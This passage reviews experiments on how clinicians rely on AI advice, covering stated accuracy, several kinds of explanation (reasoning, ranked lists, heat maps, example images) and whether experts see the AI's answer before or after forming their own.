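The study could have missed small effects, because its 92 radiologists were split into seven groups of about 13. There was a hint of an effect in the group that had watched the positive video. It accounted for only 4% of the cases in which a radiologist saw a correct suggestion and then chose a rating that was too low, while about 14% would be expected if the groups were equal. This result came from an exploratory search through many patterns, so it needs a separate test.

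Long-held attitudes may matter more than a short video. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were generally inclined to trust technology were more likely to follow an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Those with more medical experience trusted and relied on it less. These results conflict with those for the intensive care doctors, among whom attitudes played only a weak role. Even if a general inclination to trust technology does affect reliance, it is a stable trait that a hospital may not be able to change with a favourable or critical introduction.

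### Telling doctors how accurate an algorithm is

A statement about accuracy should influence a rational expert more than a general message about AI, since better advice deserves more weight. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) tested this with 157 general practitioners (GPs) in England. The GPs read 20 descriptions of patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. For each patient, they estimated the risk of cancer and said how likely they were to make an urgent referral. They then saw an unnamed algorithm's estimate and could revise both answers.

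About half of the GPs first read that the algorithm came from a study of 2.5 million patients and that it distinguished correctly between patients with and without cancer about 90% of the time. Of these 80 GPs, 72 said they would trust its estimates. At the end of the experiment, the 80 GPs rated the algorithm 0.36 points more favourably on a seven-point scale than the other GPs did. But the information had no detectable effect on their referral decisions.

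GPs completely reversed their referral decisions in only 3% of cases, so there was little change for information about the algorithm to influence. Their risk estimates are a better test, since these moved towards the algorithm by an average of 10 percentage points. In a second analysis of the experiment, *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) found that the information increased this movement by only 0.37 points (uncertainty range −1.17 to 1.90). The data favoured no effect by about three to one. A simpler, unplanned analysis put the increase at 1.42 points, but this could be due to chance.

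The average weight of advice of 0.54 mentioned earlier comes from this experiment, but GPs settled near the midpoint between their own estimate and the algorithm's in only 12% of cases. They ignored the algorithm's estimate in 29% of cases and adopted it fully in 27%.

The information may have had little effect because GPs in both groups already assumed the algorithm was good. The 90% figure was also hard to use. It meant the algorithm usually gave higher risks to patients with cancer than to patients without it. An algorithm can rank patients well and still overestimate or underestimate every risk, so a GP could not judge from the figure whether to believe an estimate of 8%.

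Doctors say that such information matters to them. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a set of interviews and group discussions about an AI that sorts chest X-rays, one doctor recalled being told that the system was highly sensitive, and said this made normal results more reassuring. That reasoning is sound, but the GP experiment shows why researchers need to check such accounts against doctors' actual decisions.

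### Claimed accuracy and the record users see

Users who work with a system for long enough can also judge it by its results. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large experiments with laypeople to test the effects of a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed. They measured how often participants changed their predictions to match the model's and how much participants said they trusted it. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could depend on observed accuracy. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) interprets this to mean that seeing how a model performs may override what people are told about its accuracy.

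Before users have such experience, even a poor accuracy figure can increase their trust. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports an experiment with fake hotel reviews in which participants trusted the machine more when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy. Guessing would also be right 50% of the time, because there were only two possible answers. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency.

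Kokje and colleagues varied the stated accuracy of an AI while keeping its actual accuracy the same. They asked 94 participants, recruited from universities, to compare pairs of faces with the help of an AI that was right about 93% of the time. They described it as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Participants who saw the 70% figure did slightly worse when the AI was right and slightly better when it was wrong, as they would if they relied on it less. But none of the direct comparisons between the three descriptions was statistically significant, and the AI was wrong on only 14 of the 192 pairs.

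An AI's record of correct advice can affect people more than a claim about its accuracy, and it can mislead them. Kokje and colleagues describe a study by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants completed a round where every AI prediction was correct and they received feedback on their own performance. They then relied more on the AI and made more mistakes when it was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment also began with a run of correct suggestions, which may have built the AI's credibility in the same way.

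Professional training does not ensure that people notice when an AI has a bad record. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictional patients with a new drug. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the classification was meaningless. The physicians learned immediately whether each patient recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

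| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective drug:** share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| **Effective drug:** judged effectiveness, 0–100 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| **Useless drug:** share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| **Useless drug:** judged effectiveness, 0–100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians' choices made the AI's mistake harder to see. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only 6 or 7 untreated for comparison. About 16 of the treated patients recovered. Among the "less sensitive" patients, the physician treated about 11, and about 8 recovered. Someone who counted recoveries after treatment, instead of comparing recovery rates with and without it, would conclude that the AI was right.

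In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this one was predicted how often they gave the drug. An earlier version with internet users produced the same pattern without stressing that the classification came from an AI, so the AI label may not have been essential either. Some deference was reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients. But by the end they had evidence against the classification, and they still judged the drug more effective in the patients the AI had favoured. In practice, such evidence is usually harder to get. *Misplaced Trust* points out that users of real systems rarely get immediate feedback on accuracy, if they get any.

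## Do explanations help experts catch the AI's errors?

Explanations often make people more willing to follow AI advice, but have rarely helped experts reject wrong advice. Radiologists who read a better-argued rationale accepted more of an AI's suggestions, both right and wrong. Explanations seem most useful when experts can check the stated reason against the patient's images and history, and know enough to see where it fails.

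An explanation can be a highlighted area on a scan, a similar past case or a paragraph of reasoning. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of their models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. For example, a doctor who learns that an AI diagnosed pneumonia from the shadow of a rib can overrule it. But a fluent explanation can also make a wrong diagnosis sound right, and a doctor may accept it without looking harder at the patient.

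Explanations that help experts check the AI's advice should lead them to follow more of its right advice and less of its wrong advice, while explanations that mainly persuade should lead them to follow more of both. Higher overall accuracy could result from either effect, because persuasion also raises accuracy when the AI is usually right.

### Step-by-step reasoning and ranked lists

The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 radiologists in the United States typed in diagnoses for 20 cases from an image quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case had a short patient description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a short answer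 with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

The table shows how accurate GPT-4 was in each format, how much the radiologists gained over the control group, and how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the list format, the table counts only the first diagnosis.

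| | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points (not significant) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 12.2 points |
| Followed right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
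| Followed wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The results support this only in comparison with the list, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far more often when those diagnoses topped the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with wrong explanations, and so did those who saw the short answer, which had almost no explanation. The list seems to have made radiologists worse at rejecting errors, and the reasoning avoided that harm.

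Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning also followed its correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). They may have recognized the diagnosis themselves and ignored the explanation, but faulty reasoning did not appear to make them more doubtful.

One of the cases suggests why lists can mislead. A 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket, and growths in her liver and spine. She had melanoma of the eye. GPT-4's step-by-step answer linked the long-standing blindness and the spread of the disease to that diagnosis. Its list of five diagnoses began with metastatic carcinoma and did not include melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

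GPT-4's accuracy differed between the formats, which complicates the comparison. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a short answer and 13 when it made a list. If every radiologist followed it, one extra right diagnosis could raise a group's accuracy by about 5 points, most of the 7.2-point advantage of reasoning over the short answer. The 30.4% figure for reasoning also comes from only four cases, and the groups did not all see the same wrong diagnoses. Some radiologists might have reached those wrong diagnoses without any AI.

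Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, radiologists who saw reasoning still did best. But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was either right or wrong in every format, the advantage disappeared. Accuracy on these cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, compared with 77.6% without AI.

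The researchers point out that matching removes cases in which the AI's help made a larger difference. The high accuracy on the remaining cases also suggests that GPT-4 was right on most of them, so radiologists would have had few errors to catch by reading its reasoning. The matched comparison therefore does not rule out a benefit, but it makes the 12.2-point gain weak evidence that radiologists checked GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so a format could also have raised their accuracy just by making them agree with GPT-4 more often.

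### Better arguments for right and wrong answers

Song and colleagues tested whether the quality of a rationale changes how radiologists respond to it. In their 2026 study, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers with different levels of expertise diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays and other scans. The readers first worked alone and then with one of two randomly assigned models, according to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*. GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. Both models gave reasons for their suggestions.

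Higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject right suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71), as we would expect if the rationales were persuading them. If a reader would otherwise reject 40% of right suggestions and accept 40% of wrong ones, these ratios mean the reader would instead reject about 35% of the right ones and accept about 53% of the wrong ones.

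Two cases show how this happened. A woman with a lump on her chest wall had a solitary fibrous tumour, but the model suggested a different tumour, synovial sarcoma. Its rationale, which scored four out of five for quality, described a well-defined mass that took up contrast dye strongly and unevenly. Four of the five readers accepted the model's diagnosis. In the other case, the model correctly diagnosed mucormycosis, a fungal infection, and explained how changes on successive scans pointed to it. Three of five readers had been wrong on their own, but all five were right after seeing the model's answer.

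Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). Readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis were also less likely to accept them, but the difference was smaller (0.80). The study had only ten readers, too few to show how much expertise is enough to protect against wrong suggestions.

Song and colleagues also did not assign good and bad rationales at random to the same diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis is easier to defend when it closely resembles the right one. Readers may have accepted synovial sarcoma because it was a plausible mistake, and might have accepted it even with a weaker rationale. The cases themselves may therefore partly explain the link between good rationales and wrong decisions.

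### Laypeople, physicians and medical students

If expertise protects people from persuasive explanations, those with little medical knowledge should be the most vulnerable. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with photographs of skin conditions in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 laypeople to tell melanoma from harmless moles. They gave 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students a harder task, which was to type their top three diagnoses from a much wider range of conditions.

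Each participant saw 12 images in one of eight conditions, which combined four kinds of display with two orders. The AI's diagnosis came with one of the following:

- its confidence alone
- a heat map of the areas that influenced it
- similar images with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation from a language model

Some participants answered before seeing the AI's output and then revised their answer. Others saw the output first and reconsidered after it had disappeared.

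An image classifier made each diagnosis, and the language model then wrote an explanation for it, even when the diagnosis was wrong. Laypeople always saw ten right diagnoses and two wrong ones. The next table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, with the AI's help.

| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
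| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with confidence alone, written explanations increased both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice by about half. The overall gain was positive only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If laypeople responded the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would do worse than confidence alone if its accuracy were below about 58%. Nature Medicine published a later version of the study in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that this version found the same gain of about 13% and loss of about 21%.

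Laypeople had trouble judging whether an explanation was good. When the AI was right, they trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, and the gap was larger for explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. The written explanations rarely mentioned a sign that was absent from the image, but they often relied on ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited its mismatched halves. Such asymmetry is a recognized warning sign of melanoma, but a layperson would not know that some harmless moles have it too.

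Physicians responded differently. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 points. They gained most when they saw only the diagnosis and its confidence (25.8 points) and least with written explanations (17.7 points), though this difference could be due to chance. Zewe reports the same order for the published version in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by only 0 to 2.1 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

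Xu and colleagues think physicians use an explanation to test a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use it to form one. Written explanations also brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which fits the idea that physicians thought about the reasons before accepting them.

### How much did the physicians have to lose?

Wrong advice can lower someone's accuracy only in cases they would have got right alone. If the physicians were right 11.5% of the time on the cases the AI got wrong, wrong advice could lower their accuracy on those cases by at most 11.5 points. Laypeople were right 69.7% of the time, so their accuracy could fall by up to 69.7 points.

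With written explanations, laypeople's accuracy fell by 21.1 points, a loss of about 30% of the right answers they would have given alone. Physicians' accuracy alone was 11.5%, so losing the same share would have lowered it by about 3.5 points. They saw about 380 wrong AI diagnoses and would have been right alone in only about 44 of those cases. The experiment could easily have missed a loss that small, especially because the 44 cases were spread over four kinds of display.

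The accuracy score also misses some over-reliance. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but the score stays at zero. The physicians were clearly willing to adopt the AI's answers, since its help almost tripled their accuracy, but we cannot work out from the change in accuracy how often they adopted its wrong ones.

The medical students are a better comparison than the laypeople because they did the same task as the physicians. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This supports the view that experience protects people, and differences in task difficulty cannot explain the result.

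Another of the study's measures is less convincing. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right, and found more of them among students than among physicians. But a physician who ignored the AI could also fit this description. If the AI was wrong on two cases, someone who is right 11.5% of the time would get both wrong 78% of the time, and so would usually count as deferential. More knowledgeable people will therefore appear less deferential on this measure even if they use the AI in the same way.

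Participants' final accuracy in the study was about the same whether they saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. But among physicians shown written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first, the largest increase for any display. Among laypeople, the share was 8.4 points higher on average when they saw the AI's answer first, but the difference was not statistically significant.

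The physicians' resilience is therefore promising but uncertain. They were also not dermatologists, and they had to diagnose each case from a single photograph, without the patient's history or an examination. A test in which unaided physicians got most cases right would show more clearly whether they could resist a persuasive explanation.

### Highlighted areas and example images

AI explanations for medical images are often purely visual. An experiment with 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, compared two such explanations for diagnoses of chest X-rays. One group saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. The other saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the disease the AI had diagnosed. Researchers call the boxes a local explanation, because they concern one particular image, and the typical example a global explanation,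 because it illustrates how the AI works in general.

Each physician read eight X-rays, usually six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. The physicians looked at each X-ray first, then saw the advice and could accept, edit or reject it.

| | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
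| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes helped physicians benefit from correct advice, but neither kind of explanation protected them from wrong advice. Physicians who rejected a wrong suggestion could still choose another wrong diagnosis, so accuracy near 25% does not mean that they accepted three-quarters of the wrong suggestions. Every group in the experiment received explanations, so the results cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

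The researchers measured what they call simple trust, or reliance without verification. Their measure combines whether physicians agreed with the advice and how quickly they decided. A physician who accepts a suggestion within a few seconds gets a high score, one who takes a long time gets a score near zero, and one who rejects it quickly gets a negative score. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with example images, whether the advice was right or wrong.

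Physicians who decided quickly may still have checked the advice carefully, because a box shows where to look. But if they had been finding problems, they should have rejected more of the wrong advice or spent longer on it. They spent about the same time on wrong advice as on right advice, and boxes did not significantly change their accuracy when the advice was wrong. However, each physician saw only about two wrong suggestions, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

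The physicians' accuracy and speed differed between the two kinds of advice, but their self-reports would not have revealed this. They rated both kinds as about equally useful and were about equally confident in their diagnoses.

Readier agreement, without any better checking, could also explain why annotations improved diagnoses in the earlier X-ray experiment, where all the advice was right.

### Explanations from a biased model

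An explanation is most likely to expose an error when the AI's reasoning is plainly bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied such a case in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray. They also saw a standard AI's predictions for three patients and a deliberately biased AI's predictions for three others.

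One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians saw only the predictions. The others also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray the AI had used. The age-biased model's heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia.

| Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI | No heat map | Heat map |
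|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased AI by 2.3 points, but this could be due to chance, since the uncertainty range runs from 2.7 points more harm to 7.2 points less. The heat maps may have helped a little, but they did not come close to preventing the harm. University of Michigan shows an X-ray on which the model highlighted areas outside the lungs, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who did not have it.

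To catch this error, a clinician had to know what the colours meant, notice that they fell on the bones, and conclude that the AI had used the wrong evidence. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. Training might therefore have made the heat maps more useful, but an image may also be a poor way to explain what a model is doing.

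### Checking a reason against the case

These results are fairly consistent with the idea that explanations expose errors only when they contain something an expert can check. A box or heat map shows which area influenced the AI, but not how it interpreted that area. If the AI highlights a real abnormality but gives it the wrong name, the highlighting doesn't reveal the mistake. The clinicians who saw the age-biased model had a better chance of catching the error because the highlighted area was clearly irrelevant, but they first had to interpret the heat map.

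An AI's written reasons give an expert points to check against the case. If the AI cites liver growths in support of a diagnosis, a radiologist can look for them on the scan. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants assessing claims found some of an AI's errors by comparing its explanations with the evidence. But they reported using the explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48.1%) than when it was right (55.5%).

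A claim can also be true without supporting the diagnosis. In the case of the chest wall tumour, a reader could confirm that the mass took up dye strongly and still be misled if the correct diagnosis would look the same. If a sign appears in 70% of patients with each tumour, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it gives no reason to prefer one diagnosis over the other. A reader has to know how the alternative looks to spot this weakness, which may be why expertise protected people better than the quality of the explanation did.

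Explanations designed around how specialists work have produced some gains. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% when they saw only an AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when it also gave reasons. The score averages their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. This small overall gain does not show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors or accepted more of its right answers. An earlier study of such a system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations also increased dermatologists' trust and confidence, which could produce either result.

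Reading an explanation also takes attention away from the case. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people planning nurses' shifts, participants spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They welcomed the explanations, and some said these made them more willing to act on the advice, but the explanations did not change how many of the AI's suggestions they accepted. The researchers compare this to "placebic" explanations, which increase trust regardless of their content. An explanation should direct experts back to the evidence if it is meant to help them check the advice.

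Outside medicine, Mishra and colleagues also tested written explanations in their experiment on used-car prices. The explanations increased appropriate reliance overall, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not show participants became better at telling right advice from wrong. Participants overruled 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from clinical research that almost all types of explanation can change how much weight clinicians give AI advice without necessarily improving their ability to judge it.

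Even a reason that passes every check may not be the one that produced the AI's answer. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a separate model wrote the explanation after the diagnosis was made. Spitzer and colleagues note that a language model's explanation of its own answer can also misrepresent how the model reached that answer. So an expert who checks the reasons is testing an argument for the diagnosis, not the process that produced it. Checking is still useful when it shows that the argument fails, but a good argument is weaker evidence that the AI is right if the same system can produce equally good arguments for a wrong diagnosis.

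No experiment described here varied how easily experts could check an explanation while keeping the diagnosis the same. Researchers could do this by showing radiologists the same wrong diagnosis with one of two rationales, either citing a sign that is missing from the scan or citing one that is present but equally common in the right diagnosis. If radiologists rejected the diagnosis with the first rationale but accepted it with the second, explanations would be helping them catch errors only when the rationale contradicts what they can see.

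## Does it matter whether experts see the AI's answer before forming their own?

Experts tend to agree with an AI more when they see its answer before forming their own. This makes them more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong. These effects partly cancel out, and some trials have found little difference in overall accuracy. In an AI-first workflow, the expert sees the AI's answer from the start. In a human-first workflow, the expert records an independent answer before seeing the AI's, and may then revise it.

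### How an early answer becomes an anchor

Anchoring is the tendency to judge closer to an answer one has already seen. Seeing the AI's answer first can narrow what an expert looks for. A radiologist who opens an X-ray already labelled "pneumonia" may look for clouding in the lungs, find some, and stop before noticing a broken rib. The label can also change how the radiologist interprets the image, so that a faint shadow they would otherwise have ignored seems to confirm the diagnosis.

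*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper on radiologists reading chest X-rays, provides evidence that AI advice draws attention away from the patient's clinical history. Without AI, the history improved the radiologists' assessments most in the cases where it had the most to add. When they also saw the AI's predictions, this pattern reversed. They worked as hard as before but engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's. Some of this was reasonable, because a better reading of the image leaves less for the history to add. But the history's value fell about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. The experiment compared advice with no advice, so it does not show whether giving the advice after the radiologists had formed their own judgement would have avoided the problem.

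An expert who sees the AI's answer first also forms no independent judgement, so they may never discover that they would have disagreed. Suppose an expert is right in 85% of cases and an AI in 90%, each case has two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 100 errors, and the expert working alone would get 85 of those cases right. If both answer independently, they disagree on 220 cases, including the 85 that the AI gets wrong and the expert gets right. The expert can then re-examine those 220 cases instead of all 1,000.

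But the AI is right in the other 135 disagreements, so an expert who always keeps their own answer gains nothing from the advice. Experts can also anchor on their own first answer, especially if changing it means reopening a case they thought they had finished.

Time pressure may make experts rely more on the AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's on average, and further when they were short of time. Part of that increase may be sensible, since hurried judgements are less reliable, but hurried experts also have less chance to check the advice.

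### Provisional answers from veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this information from the start, while the other eight had to record provisional answers first. The researchers used the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists as the correct answer, and favoured images on which those radiologists had often disagreed.

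| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Recording a provisional answer made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI. The difference in overall agreement looks small partly because most of the possible findings were absent. The AI flagged only 11% of possible findings, so someone who answered "no" every time would have agreed with it 89% of the time.

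Fogliato and colleagues estimated that crossing the AI's 60% threshold for flagging a finding raised the chance that a radiologist marked it as present by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 in the human-first group. Findings just above the threshold should be only slightly more likely to be present than those just below it. The human-first radiologists rarely changed an answer after seeing the flags, so much of their 11-point jump probably reflects differences between the findings. The 13-point gap between the groups is therefore better evidence of anchoring than the full 24-point jump.

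Anchoring was weaker for findings that required immediate care. The AI-first group marked 67% of these as present when the AI flagged them, and the human-first group marked 65%. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the urgent findings and given the flags less attention.

After seeing the AI's advice, the human-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. This was probably too few. They still disagreed with the AI on 11% of findings, and it was 4 percentage points more accurate than they were. Because each finding had only two possible answers, the AI must have been right in about two-thirds of those disagreements.

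They also seemed less troubled by disagreeing with the AI. When they marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the AI-first group. Recording provisional answers did not noticeably lengthen the task, which took about 190 seconds per image in both groups. The experiment included only 19 radiologists, so it could not measure small differences precisely, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

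### Gains and losses from going AI-first

Fogliato and colleagues also reported accuracy separately for right and wrong AI advice, for the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree most. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its advice first were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who first formed their own judgement. When the AI was wrong, the two groups were right 62% and 66% of the time, respectively. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but they illustrate how seeing the advice first could help radiologists when the AI is right and mislead them when it is wrong.

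If the AI is right on 940 of 1,000 findings, the AI-first group gets about 19 more of those 940 right (940 × 0.02) and about 2 fewer of the other 60 right (60 × 0.04). The next table shows the same calculation for less accurate AIs, assuming experts respond to them in the same way.

| AI's accuracy | Extra correct answers when the AI is right | Correct answers lost when the AI is wrong | Net effect of AI-first, per 1,000 findings |
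|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 18.8 | 2.4 | +16.4 |
| 80% | 16.0 | 8.0 | +8.0 |
| 67% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 20.0 | −10.0 |

In every row, experts who see the AI's answer first catch fewer of its errors than those who form their own answer first. They still do better overall when the AI is strong, because it makes few errors. Even then, showing the AI's answer first could do more harm than good if the errors this causes are much more serious than those it prevents. With the 94%-accurate AI, they would have to be about eight times as serious.

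### A randomized trial with a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both workflows with 70 US clinicians, almost all in internal medicine. The clinicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. It suggested diagnoses and next steps, compared its analysis with the clinician's, and criticized each diagnosis.

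The AI-first group had 27 clinicians. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources, such as medical reference works and Google, and then consulted the AI. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the clinicians' reasoning, final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Human-first | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
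| AI alone | 87% |

Both workflows beat conventional resources, but the difference between them could be due to chance. The estimated gap was 3.0 percentage points in favour of AI-first, with an uncertainty range from 1.7 points in favour of human-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so the result does not show that the two workflows are equally good.

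The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (uncertainty range 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient. The groups scored about the same on evidence for and against each diagnosis. The advantage is promising but needs confirmation, because it was a secondary result in an exploratory trial and the statistical test compared individual cases without accounting for each clinician having completed several.

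The 75% score comes from the human-first group's initial answers, so part of the group's improvement may have come from taking a second look. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these clinicians often revised their answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The system may have encouraged revision by showing the two analyses side by side and requiring clinicians to choose whether to keep or change their answers.

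That comparison appeared automatically in the human-first workflow but was optional in the AI-first one, so the groups differed in more than the order of the answers. The AI also failed to display it in 10% of human-first cases, and six human-first clinicians did not fully follow the instructions. These problems may have lowered the human-first scores.

The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, and showing experts the AI's answer first should work best under those conditions. Everett and colleagues pooled all the cases when they compared the workflows, so their results do not show which group was better at catching the AI's mistakes.

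The design of the collaboration may matter more than the order. In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring, access to ordinary GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores, while both of Everett and colleagues' workflows produced clear gains. But Everett and colleagues' participants also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

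### Other trials with professionals

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* compared physicians who made diagnoses with early AI advice, later advice or none. All of them explained their thinking aloud. The human-first group, who saw the advice after making an initial diagnosis, were the most accurate, and those without advice were the least accurate. The human-first physicians also examined the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at telling right advice from wrong. Thinking aloud may have made the physicians more reflective than they would be in ordinary work, which could help explain why they did not simply dismiss the advice the way the veterinary radiologists usually did.

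The better order may also depend on the difficulty of the case. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced physiatrists, doctors who specialize in rehabilitation, used both workflows to diagnose swallowing disorders from videos. The human-first workflow helped them reflect on cases of medium difficulty but could make them less accurate on hard ones. The researchers think that once the physiatrists had committed to an answer, being contradicted by an AI threatened their sense of themselves as experts. The AI-first workflow provoked less resistance but risked automation bias on easier cases. A hospital could choose the order by difficulty only if it could identify the hard cases in advance.

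When the AI was wrong, both laypeople and physicians in Xu and colleagues' skin-condition experiment did worse if they had seen its answer before forming their own.

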